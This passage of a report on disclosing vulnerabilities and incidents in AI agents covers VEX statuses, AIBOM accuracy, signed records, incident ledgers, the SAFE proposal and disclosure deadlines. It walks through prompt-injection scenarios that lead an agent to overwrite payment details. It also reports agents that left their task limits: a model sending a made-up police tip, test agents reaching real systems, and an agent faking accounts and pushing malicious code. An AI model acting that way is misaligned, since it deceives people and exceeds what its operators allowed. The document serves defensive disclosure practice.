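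Some of the figures are also inconsistent. If precision rose from 0.71 to 0.96 and recall from 0.88 to 0.92 on the same cases, false positives should have fallen by nearly 90%, but the paper reports a fall of at most 42%. The 31% share of changed outcomes is hard to interpret, because the paper applies it to AI-specific artefacts in one place and to vulnerability cases in another. It can't be a share of the artefacts, since only 17% of them had a known vulnerability. Static matching flagged all the AI-specific vulnerability cases, and 54% of them turned out not to be exploitable, but the paper doesn't explain why the share of changed outcomes is lower than that. The direction of the results is plausible, but a deployer shouldn't plan staffing around the exact percentages.

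The system's treatment of missing evidence is a bigger concern. When Radanliev and colleagues removed some of the runtime data, the rules tended towards "not affected". They call this conservative, but it is the wrong default for a security team, and "under investigation" would be more accurate. If the invoice agent happened to receive no attachments during the observed run, the system could clear it on the grounds that it never writes files, even though the next email could contain an attachment that it saves.

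Synthetic workloads can't show how attackers would behave, because the people who design the workloads decide which tools run and which connections the agent makes. A real attacker tries to make the agent do something it hasn't done before. The tests also left out the model's output so that every repeat would give the same result, but this removed the route by which a planted instruction reaches a tool. Simulated records also can't show how often real inventories are wrong, or whether deployers would respond faster. A trial in working companies, using vulnerabilities that other people had confirmed as exploitable or harmless, would answer many of these questions.

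### A hosted model with no fixed version

VEX assigns a status to a product version, but a provider may change a hosted model's filters several times without changing the model's name. The invoice agent's record would still list "example-model 4.1". The provider should instead give the period of exposure, such as 3 March at 09:00 UTC to 5 March at 14:00 UTC, so that a deployer can check whether its agent used the service during that time. CSAF's draft has fields for the dates of discovery, disclosure and first known exploitation, but none for the start and end of exposure, so those times would also have to go in a note.

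During a gradual release, no single status is accurate for every customer. For example, European customers might get the fix on Monday and American customers on Wednesday. The provider could list each region as a separate product until all of them have the fix.

Deployers can't install anything, but they can reduce the agent's permissions until the fix arrives and then search their logs from the period of exposure. If the provider has only made the attack succeed less often, the status should remain "affected".

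### A flaw shared by many agents

Suppose a researcher finds a new form of hidden instruction that works against a popular model, and 40 companies sell agents built on that model. The researcher could report it to all 40, but the model's provider is a better first contact because it can test the attack and usually knows its commercial customers. Each agent's developer then has to repeat the test with its own tools and safeguards, because an agent that cannot send data out may face little danger from an attack that steals emails from another agent's inbox. Until the developer has done so, the right status for its agent is "under investigation".

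A VEX statement has to refer to a vulnerability that already has an identifier, but under NVIDIA's rule the 40 developers would have no CVE identifier in common. CSAF allows non-CVE identifiers, so the model's provider could issue its own number and each developer could cite it beside its agent's CVE identifier. Deployers could then search for the shared number, or for the model's name in their own records, without waiting for the slowest of the 40 developers.

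Private coordination works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The provider has no complete list of who uses the model, and hundreds of developers are unlikely to keep a secret for long. A public notice with temporary measures, such as switching off outgoing email, may be the only way to reach everyone.

### When the deployer finds the flaw

Sometimes the deployer is the first to find a flaw. Suppose the invoice company's security team discovers the overwritten bank details before any researcher reports the problem. The team should remove the agent's write access immediately, because it can limit the damage without knowing whose fault the flaw is. Then it has to decide whom to tell. The cause could be the file server, the orchestration code or the model, and each may have a different supplier.

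The security record shows the team which parts could be at fault. The team can test the file server alone with the same file name, and if the file still lands in the wrong folder, the report should go to the server's developer. If the server behaves correctly, the team can swap the other parts one at a time. If it can't find the cause, it should send the report to the agent's developer and name the other suppliers involved, so that each doesn't assume another is dealing with it. This is practical only if the record includes a security contact for every part.

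The report should include the versions, permissions and settings, the text that triggered the attack, and the number of attempts and successes. The original email may contain a supplier's bank details, so the team should repeat the attack with a made-up invoice and send that version. If the server's developer finds that the fault comes from a library it uses, it has to pass the report on to the library's developer.

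A deployer that reports a flaw to its supplier should ask for a reference number and save it in its record of the flaw. The eventual advisory may describe the flaw in terms the company doesn't recognise, and without the number the company could treat the flaw as new. If the supplier never replies, a CNA of last resort may be able to assign an identifier, which at least lets other deployers refer to the same flaw.

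## Keeping the record accurate and verifiable

The invoice company could rank its five agents only because it trusted its own records. Suppose the payroll agent's entry lists version 1.2.2 of the file server, which contains the fix, but the agent is running 1.2.1. This error could have happened in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| What went wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
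| The entry was false from the start | The developer meant to include 1.2.2 but packaged 1.2.1 | Generate the entry from the software itself and have someone else check it |
| Somebody tampered with it | An attacker who wants the flaw to stay open changed "1.2.1" to "1.2.2" | Hashes and digital signatures |
| It went out of date | An administrator restored an old backup that contained 1.2.1 | A date on each entry and a new check after every change |

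A signature would expose only the attacker's edit, because the developer would have signed its own mistake in good faith and the backup the administrator restored would still have a valid signature.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single byte gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a matching hash. A deployer that downloads the file server can compute its hash and compare it with the one the developer published. A match proves that the two files are identical, but not that they are safe, since every copy of the malicious LiteLLM 1.82.7 also matched its hash.

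Hashes don't help if an attacker can replace the published hash along with the file. A digital signature closes that gap:

1. The developer creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
2. The developer computes the hash of the security record and uses the private key to produce a signature from it.
3. The deployer computes the hash of the record it received and uses the public key to check the signature against it.
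4. If anyone has changed the record or signed it with a different key, the check fails.

A successful signature check proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this record. The deployer still has to know that the public key belongs to the developer and that nobody has stolen the private key. As with a signed Agent Card, a valid signature doesn't show that the record's claims are true.

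An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, such as a record of how someone made or tested it. The in-toto framework produces one for each step of a process, with hashes of the files that went in and came out. A verifier checks the signatures and confirms that the files leaving one step are the same as those entering the next. If someone swaps the file server between the build and the packaging, the hashes no longer match. An attestation from an independent party that ran the step is stronger evidence than a developer's attestation to its own build.

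### Why a deployer can't hash a hosted model

A deployer can't hash a hosted model, because hashing requires the model file and the provider sends only the model's replies. Hashing the replies wouldn't help, because the same model can answer the same question differently. Hashing the name "example-model 4.1" would be worse, because the hash would look official but stay the same when the provider changes the weights.

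The deployer should therefore follow CISA's rule and record the hash as "unknown". SPDX has a standard value, NoAssertion, for fields where the author makes no claim. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates AIBOMs and enters NoAssertion when a licence is unclear. In the provider's own record, the right value would be "withheld", because the provider can compute the hash.

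The deployer can still record the model's name, any dated identifier the service returns, the service's address and the times the agent used it. If the provider later announces a period of exposure, those times will be more useful than a hash.

### Giving an agent a version number

A version number normally labels identical copies of a program. Two copies of "invoice agent 3.0" may behave differently, because several parts can change without a new release:

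| Part | Who can change it | How the deployer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider | From an announcement, or from changed behaviour |
| System prompt | The developer or the deployer | By comparing hashes |
| Memory | Anyone whose email the agent reads | By logging each change |
| Remote tools | Their publishers | By hashing the descriptions at each connection, though not the code behind them |

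*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that a server's tool names and input formats steer the agent, as well as its descriptions. Remote tools are still easy to overlook because a package list may seem to cover them.

The 2025 workshop report by Nichols and colleagues proposes combining two kinds of evidence. The developer would first pin down whatever it can, such as the source code, the settings and the container (the packaged program with everything it needs). It would then run a standard set of tests and keep the results as a profile of the agent's behaviour. If two agents match on all the pinned-down parts but get clearly different results, something else has probably changed. The report claims only that the tests can at least show when two agents have become less alike, and for which tasks.

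The report's list of fixed parts should not include model endpoints, the addresses at which hosted models receive requests, because a provider can replace the model behind an endpoint without changing its address.

The behavioural tests also need to be large if they are to detect small changes. Suppose the rate of successful injection attacks rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs roughly this many independent attempts on each version:

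*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 attempts, while detecting a rise from 2% to 20% takes about 45. A small test run after every change can therefore catch a severe decline but not a moderate one.

A workable version identifier would be a hash of the list of fixed parts, recorded with the date and results of the latest tests. Memory should be left out of the hash if it changes with every message, but it can be included for the disposable agents that the workshop report also discusses, which start each job from the same clean state.

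### AIBoMGen: a record signed during training

Developers could avoid some false entries by letting another party write the record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for model training. Developers upload a dataset, a model and the training settings, but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the inputs, settings, software environment and results. It then hashes the files, writes an in-toto attestation and signs an AIBOM in CycloneDX format. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the record, or whether a particular model file is the one the training produced.

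Making the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all artefacts. In their security evaluation, they discuss the possible attacks in prose but don't report how many alterations they tried or caught. The claim is still credible for files altered after training, because hashes are designed to detect such changes.

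The platform guarantees less about its inputs. If a developer uploads a poisoned dataset in a valid format, the platform will train on it and sign an accurate record of the training. It also supports only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, so it couldn't yet train the language model in an agent. The record covers only training, so for the invoice agent it would leave out the system prompt, the file server and the payment permission. An attacker who stole the signing key could also forge records.

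### AI Risk Scanning: tests on the model file

Nathanson and colleagues developed the AI Risk Scanning framework after their long AIBOM questionnaire proved too hard to fill in and verify. The framework has 41 fields covering the model's identity, the safety of its file format, its structure, its behaviour in tests and its evaluation results. Where possible, a program fills in each field by checking the model, so the record contains a test result instead of the publisher's claim.

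The scanner was tested on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It blocked a file in one of the formats that can run hidden code when a program loads the model. It also rejected a model file in which a single byte had changed, because the hash no longer matched, and accepted the unaltered file.

The behavioural test, which looked for signs that certain texts had contaminated the model's training data, was much weaker. On the AUC scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, it scored 0.646 with contamination and 0.512 in the control, with a sample size of only 30. Nathanson and colleagues say such probes are suitable for deciding what to investigate, not for approving a model. Accordingly, only eight of their 41 fields are mandatory, and none of the eight is a behavioural test. A record could therefore meet every mandatory requirement without showing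 whether the model has a backdoor.

The framework excludes tools, data connectors, document stores and agents by design. It also requires the model's files, so it can't check the weights of a hosted model. A developer with an open-weight model could use it alongside a platform like AIBoMGen to document where the weights came from and whether the file is intact. Neither would have revealed the path flaw in the file server.

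### How accurate generated records are

Most SBOMs come from programs that read a project's files, and these programs make many mistakes. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) tested four popular generators (GitHub's, Microsoft's, and the open-source Syft and Trivy). They compared the output for 600 projects with a reference list they built with each language's own package tools.

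| Language | Share of real components found, worst to best tool | Share of found components with the correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 32.3% to 66.4% | 21.6% to 69.8% |
| Java | 36.9% to 98.4% | 53.7% to 95.6% |
| JavaScript | 26.5% to 86.7% | 66.9% to 90.4% |

The Python results matter most for agents, because much of the software around language models, including LiteLLM, is written in Python. Even the best tool missed about a third of the components. Many tools also listed components that weren't in the reference list, so the best Python F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 47.9%.

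Package versions are missing from SBOMs partly because project files omit them. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked at 9,575 Python entries without a version in GitHub's SBOMs. In 62% of cases, the project's main requirements file named the package but gave no version. A search of the OSV database for version 77.0.3 of the package setuptools returned two vulnerabilities, while a search without a version returned six. Someone without the version then has to work out which of the six apply.

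*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six tools on up to 100 Python projects and found even lower accuracy. One tool found nothing, and the other five detected between 12% and 59% of the packages. The two studies also had different results for which tools are good. Microsoft's tool gave the right version for 69.8% of the Python components it found in the first study, but had a version accuracy of 11% in the second.

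Much of that gap probably comes from how the studies defined the right answer. Bhuiyan and colleagues installed each Python project and listed the versions that were installed. Wang and colleagues used the packages that projects declared, 74.4% of which had no stated version. For those packages, they counted a tool as correct only if it left the version blank. A tool that worked out the installed version of such a package would therefore be right in the first study and wrong in the second. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) describes similar differences in how other researchers build their reference lists. Vulnerability matching depends on the installed version, although a fresh installation today may differ from the one a deployer made six months ago.

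Updating the generator can change the record too. When Wang and colleagues ran newer versions of the same six tools a year later, the results matched each tool's earlier output for only about half of the packages. A deployer that compares this month's record with last month's could mistake differences caused by a tool update for dozens of changes to its agent. The record should therefore include the generating tool's name and version, and the deployer should run the old and new versions side by side before switching.

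Attackers can also exploit these errors. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) cites research showing that attackers can manipulate the contents of an SBOM by writing project files that confuse the generator. A developer might then sign the record without knowing it is false.

There is less evidence on AI-specific fields. Pepe and colleagues used AIGen to generate 124 fields for eight small machine-learning projects and rated the results themselves. They judged 59% perfect and 32% good, with only minor details missing. Settings and measurements copied from a tracking system were consistently perfect. A language model wrote the descriptive fields from code and documentation and occasionally invented facts. A reader can't tell which sentences are invented, so the record should mark every field that a language model wrote.

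*AgentBound* (2025) compared automatically generated permission lists with lists written by people for 48 MCP servers. With 17 possible permissions per server, the two agreed on 787 of 816 decisions, or 96%. Some of that agreement was easy to reach, because most servers don't use the rarer permissions. Most of the errors were omissions. An omitted permission makes the server look safer than it is to people who only read the list, whereas in a sandbox that enforces the list, it only stops the server from doing something until someone allows it.

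### Declared and observed records

A *declared* record contains what the developer says the agent includes and may do, while an *observed* record contains what a monitoring program detected in the running system. Each misses things that the other can show.

Declared records miss whatever people add outside the normal process. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 images on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. Just over half contained software installed by hand, and prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations. The tools also failed to identify 22.7% of the packages that were running, some of which had known vulnerabilities. Radanliev and colleagues argue for runtime records partly because software increasingly loads components while it is running, after a static list is finished.

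Records based on observed behaviour, like the automated VEX advisories, can miss a permission that the agent hasn't used yet. The deployer should therefore check permissions in the settings of the login system and the sandbox, which show what the agent could do.

The most useful results come from comparing the two:

| Result | Likely explanation | What the deployer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Declared but never observed | The part is unused, or nothing has triggered it yet | Keep it in the record and consider removing it from the agent |
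| Observed but not declared | The developer forgot it, an employee added it, or an attacker planted it | Investigate immediately |
| Different versions | One record is out of date | Correct it and repeat the vulnerability check |

Such comparisons need trustworthy earlier copies, and Dutta and Moharir note that their records can be signed and archived for each release. The monitoring program and its signing key should both be outside the agent. Nichols and colleagues warn that logs generated by agents may not match the agents' actions, or may be altered before anyone checks them. If an agent held its own signing key, an attacker who hijacked it could produce false records with valid signatures.

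Declared records mainly take staff time. Nathanson and colleagues found that filling in their AIBOM by hand was unsustainable at scale. With this burden in mind, the group that designed SPDX's AI fields made only five of the 20 fields in the AI profile mandatory and favoured information that real projects were likely to have, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025). Observed records are quick to produce once the monitoring is in place, but the deployer also has to store the logs and pay someone to investigate mismatches, neither of which is included in AIBoMGen's fraction of a second.

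The two kinds of record also expose different secrets. A declared record can reveal a developer's suppliers, data sources and system prompt. Publishing only a hash of the prompt mostly protects it, but if the prompt is short and predictable, a competitor can hash likely wordings until one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the prompt before hashing it and keeping that value secret.

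Observed records can expose the deployer's data. The invoice agent's logs contain suppliers' names, file names and possibly bank details, and sending the logs to an outside service for analysis would create a new way for this data to leak. AIGen can run its language model locally so that a company's source code stays on its own machines. A deployer can likewise keep the full logs in-house and send the developer only the component names, versions and mismatches needed to correct the declared record.

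## What is disclosed today, and the reasons to disclose or withhold

An accurate record only helps people who can see it. The invoice company can read its own logs, but it depends on its suppliers to disclose information about the parts it bought. Few suppliers publish safety results for their agents, and after an incident, suppliers often leave out details that would let other companies check their own systems.

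### What developers publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the most careful count of what is disclosed, looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents. It chose them from 95 candidates found by searching with language models. To qualify, an agent had to be able to do most of a task alone, plan towards a broad goal, change things through tools and handle loosely worded requests. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming and suited to general tasks, and either the product or its maker had to be prominent. These rules exclude narrow coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and anything a company built for its own use.

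Seven researchers filled in the entries. Each covered the same fields for all 30 agents, so one person decided what counted as, for example, a sandbox. They relied on public documents and demonstrations and ran no security tests. They wrote "None found" when they had found no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that the thing didn't exist. At least one colleague checked each of the 1,350 entries, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% replied, and just four companies provided substantive comments.

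| What the researchers found in public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or other programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

Some of these counts are uncertain. The researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, but they list only three of the other seven as having documented tests. The remaining four may include cases like HubSpot's Breeze agents, which went through an outside penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) with no published method or results. The researchers also report four agent-specific system cards in their findings but two in one of the case studies.

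Of the 240 safety entries, 135 (56%) were empty. Across the whole index, 227 entries were empty. If both counts follow the same rule, only about 8% of the entries on other subjects were empty. Agents for businesses had the highest share of empty safety entries (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had it in only one.

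The researchers gave an agent no credit for tests of the model inside it. An agent built on Claude counts as having no safety results even if Anthropic has tested that version of Claude thoroughly. This rule is right for a security record because an agent's tools and permissions can change the result. Leon Staufer, the lead author, says in Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model.

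But an empty entry doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests. A company that sells to businesses may show its results to customers under a confidentiality agreement. The index also stops at 31 December 2025, so developers may have filled some gaps since. For vulnerability notices, the most worrying finding may be that 12 agents have no documented reporting programme, because a researcher who finds a flaw in one of them has no obvious place to send it.

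### What companies reveal after an incident

The AI security company Manifold Security keeps a ledger of public cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger held 59 incidents on 30 October 2026, all from July 2025 to September 2026. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of them (about 14) and gave the exact model and version in 12% (about seven). The median time from the agent's first action in the incident to disclosure was 70 days.

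Manifold's count needs some caution because Manifold is a vendor that benefits if companies worry about agents. IT Brew doesn't explain how Manifold chose the incidents or what a company had to reveal for a root cause to count as fully disclosed. A stricter definition of "fully" would lower the 24%.

The 70-day figure probably understates the typical delay. An incident from September could enter the October ledger only if somebody disclosed it within about two months, and incidents that stay secret never enter at all. Because the count starts before the company knows about the incident, the figure also combines delay in noticing it with delay in disclosing it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives an example of each. One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia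 police, and nobody noticed for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini in May. Better monitoring would shorten the first kind of delay, while the second also depends on how quickly a company investigates and decides to disclose.

Reports with little detail also make incidents hard to study. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, which evaluates AI models, grades how far agents overstepped their tasks and how much they deceived people. METR says the limited public material often makes this grading difficult, and it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never caught.

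### Which details let outsiders act

The versions and times in LiteLLM's notice were enough for its customers to act on. A notice about an agent's misbehaviour needs other details as well. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations' systems during security tests. According to TechRadar, the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. Other companies that test agents can use this explanation to check their own network connections. A company that had installed the malicious PyPI package from one of these incidents needed the package's name and version instead.

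The UK AI Security Institute published a report on its own case five days later. During a test, one of its agents researched the maintainer of an open-source project, created false accounts to fake support for its proposals and tried to get real people, or their coding assistants, to run malicious code. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* notes that the institute told GitHub before publishing. GitHub suspended the agent's account, helped remove what the agent had left behind and notified the affected users. To do this, GitHub presumably needed the account name and the location of the code far more than the name of the model.

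| Detail | Who can use it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Package names and versions | Deployers | Find and remove the bad software |
| Start and end of the exposure | Deployers | Search the right part of their logs |
| Accounts and addresses the agent used | Platforms and victims | Block them and trace what they did |
| Exact model, version and settings | Developers of similar agents | Try to reproduce the behaviour |
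| Which safeguards were on | Deployers | Judge whether the case applies to them |
| Root cause | Anyone with a similar set-up | Look for the same mistake |

The safeguards matter in the institute's case because it had deliberately given the agent internet access and had switched off the model provider's filters against hacking. A deployer who read only that "an agent attacked an open-source project" might conclude that the commercial product launches such attacks with its usual protections on.

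### What an incident record adds to a vulnerability record

A vulnerability record describes a flaw that may exist in thousands of installations. An incident record describes one event, including what an agent actually did with its powers. For the invented flaw in the file server, the two might look like this:

| | Vulnerability record | Incident record |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Versions 1.1.0 to before 1.2.2 save files outside the permitted folder | The invoice agent overwrote one supplier's bank details |
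| Time | First affected and first fixed versions | 6 May, 14:10; discovered 9 May |
| Authority | The attack requires write access | The agent used write access and its own account |
| Safeguards | Removing write access blocks the attack | A person approved the payment but saw the false details |
| Harm | An attacker could alter stored data | The company sent €8,400 to the wrong account |
| Evidence | Steps to repeat the attack | The email, the tool calls and the approval log |

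The incident record shows that the approval step failed in practice, which no list of affected versions could show. An incident record and a vulnerability record can each exist without the other. EchoLeak was a vulnerability with no known incident. An agent that misreads an ordinary request and deletes the wrong folder causes an incident without an attacker or a known flaw in any product. If investigators later find a flaw, they should link the two records.

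In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the causes of AI agent incidents into system factors, such as the model's training data; contextual factors, such as a prompt injection during the task; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding the request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools. Public incident databases rarely contain any of this, so the paper recommends that developers and deployers keep it and give it to investigators on request.

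One registry already uses fixed fields of this kind. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives each event a permanent number and records what the agent did, what made it do so, what it could reach, whether a safeguard held and whether a real party suffered harm. Enkrypt AI is a vendor, but each record quotes a sentence from its source, so readers can check how the event was coded. The registry can't recover details that the source left out.

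Definitions of an AI incident still differ. In slides for a NIST workshop in May, McGregor divided AI incidents into accidents, security incidents and misuse, and listed common data fields among the possible next steps. NIST, the NSA and CISA then published practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of very capable agents. Under these practices, according to TechRadar, an action caused by prompt injection is "instructed" and so falls outside the document's main category of incident. That would exclude the invoice agent's false payment, although most deployers worry about this kind of event.

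### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a confidential channel for such records, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the proposal as a draft for public comment. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote it with other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The exchange would collect reports of incidents and near misses, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and publish advice, which could include reusable tests, detection rules and machine-readable policies.

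Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives three events that members would have to report under the draft: an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. Members would have to report these events regardless of the agent's "intent", even when its belief that it was in a simulation may explain what happened. Members would also preserve the prompts, the agent's action logs and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved.

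| Time limit | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, if appropriate |
| 90 days | Gives an update on the remedies |

If companies kept to this timetable, the details would reach the public much sooner than they do in Manifold's ledger. But the draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, makes the 30-day report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which a cautious lawyer could invoke in almost any case. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies behind the summer's best-known incidents, weren't members of the alliance at the time, so they had no obligation to take part.

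The organisers compare SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others. An NVIDIA executive told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The SAFE draft's main weakness is that it has no formal safe harbour, so a company's report could later be used against it in court. Julien Soriano of NVIDIA said there had been "very little pushback", but handing over the logs of an embarrassing failure is much harder for a company than agreeing with a draft in August.

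*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and discusses mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary channels. For agents, it would be sensible to require reports of serious harm and protect people who voluntarily report near misses. SAFE, whose membership is voluntary, requires its members to report both serious harm and near misses.

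### The case for withholding, and its limits

The strongest reason to withhold details is that some flaws have no complete fix. If a developer publishes a sentence that makes a popular model forward private email, attackers can copy it the same day, and deployers have no update to install. The same sentence may also work on other companies' models. That is a good argument for keeping the attack text private. Deployers can do without it, but they need to know which agents are affected and whether switching off outgoing email would help.

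Keeping the text private also protects less than it used to. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand describes being the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing. For another product, a language model helped him turn a published fix into a working attack in half an hour. These were ordinary software bugs and only a few cases, so they don't show how quickly people rediscover a particular prompt injection. But participants in Gray Swan's competition broke all 13 models they attacked, which suggests capable attackers don't depend on developers' notices.

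If a developer releases a fix without an advisory, as the file server's developer might, attackers can still find the flaw by comparing version 1.2.2 with 1.2.1. Withholding the advisory therefore mostly hides the flaw from the people who need to install the fix.

Trade secrets are a narrower reason to withhold information. A developer may not want its rivals to know which model it uses or what its system prompt contains. It can tell customers the model's name in confidence and publish only a hash of the prompt. The case for keeping the whole permission list secret is weaker, because a deployer can't safely connect an agent to its email without knowing what the agent could do there.

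Liability is a harder objection to disclosure to answer. Mondaq lists breach of a platform's terms, unauthorised access to computers and misrepresentation among the legal questions raised by the summer's incidents. A detailed report of what an agent did could help anyone who wants to sue. The company that writes the report bears that risk while other companies get most of the benefit, so even a well-meaning company may say as little as possible. Legal protection for prompt reports or a penalty for failing to report might change that, but telling the company that openness is good for the industry won't.

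### Telling different people at different times

Disclosure can happen in stages. In 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began announcing flaws within about a week of reporting them to the supplier. At that point it gives only the supplier, the product and the date the disclosure deadline expires, and it publishes the technical details later. The change was meant to reduce the "upstream patch gap" (Willis, 2025), in which one supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its software haven't yet passed it on. Agents have many suppliers, so they are likely to have many such gaps.

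For the file server, the stages could look like this:

| Who | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| The server's developer | Everything, including the malicious file name | Immediately |
| Companies that include the server in their products | Affected versions, the draft fix and a test for it | As soon as the fix works |
| The public | That the server has a flaw, and the deadline | Within about a week |
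| All deployers | Identifier, affected versions, required permission and temporary measures | When the fix is out, or earlier if attacks begin |
| The public | Technical details | After deployers have had time to update |

Each stage that stays private favours those with access to it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that large US banks with access have been sharing findings with community and regional banks that have none. It also reports that partners must still allow time for fixes and avoid releasing details that attackers could use. Sharing findings is better than leaving the smaller banks out, but what they learn depends on what the larger banks choose to pass on.

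The private stage of a disclosure can also end early. The Decoder describes a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, for which a researcher had negotiated a five-day embargo with the companies that distribute Linux. Other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours, before any distributor had a fix ready. A staged disclosure plan should therefore include a short public notice, written in advance, listing temporary measures deployers can take.

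### Disclosure deadlines

A deadline stops a supplier from delaying indefinitely. For years the usual period was 90 days from the private report, after which the finder could publish whether or not a fix existed. In November 2026 Anthropic announced shorter periods for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. Anthropic's own policy confirms that the new timelines apply to reports made from 1 January 2027, and that earlier ones keep the 90-day deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* gives the details:

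| | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaws already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Outside coordinator brought in if nobody replies | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Full technical details after a fix | 45 days | 30 days |

Suppose Claude finds the flaw in the file server, Anthropic rates it high severity, and the developer releases a fix on day 20. Anthropic would publish the full details on day 50 instead of day 65. If the developer has no fix by day 30, Anthropic could disclose the flaw then, and deployers would have to rely on removing write access.

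The new deadline doesn't generally apply to flaws that outsiders report in Claude. Anthropic is setting a faster pace for the suppliers to which it reports flaws than it has promised for its own products. It can't promise to fully fix prompt injection by any date, but it could commit to a date for publishing the affected versions, the useful restrictions and the latest attack success rate.

Other finders have chosen different periods. Project Zero will move from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It uses the same period for all severities because it believes severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open-ended by default, on the grounds that more complex bugs may need more collaboration and time.

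The main objection to short deadlines is that finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. Some reports were probably too recent for a fix, but the backlog is large. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will "burn out and give up". The same article gives a count of 100,000 vulnerabilities for 2026 so far, well above the earlier forecast for the whole year.

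Anthropic tries to reduce the burden on maintainers by including a proposed fix where it can and by agreeing on a pace with projects that would receive many reports. Deployers also need good metadata when the vulnerabilities are published. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found that only 14 entries in Anthropic's public ledger listed a CVE identifier, although every vulnerability in it had one. The ledger also left out the answers used to calculate the severity scores. A security team that searched it by CVE identifier would have missed most of the entries.

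### Duties in force and duties still to come

The strongest legal duty to report vulnerabilities comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of digital products to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. They must also inform affected users, in a machine-readable format where appropriate.

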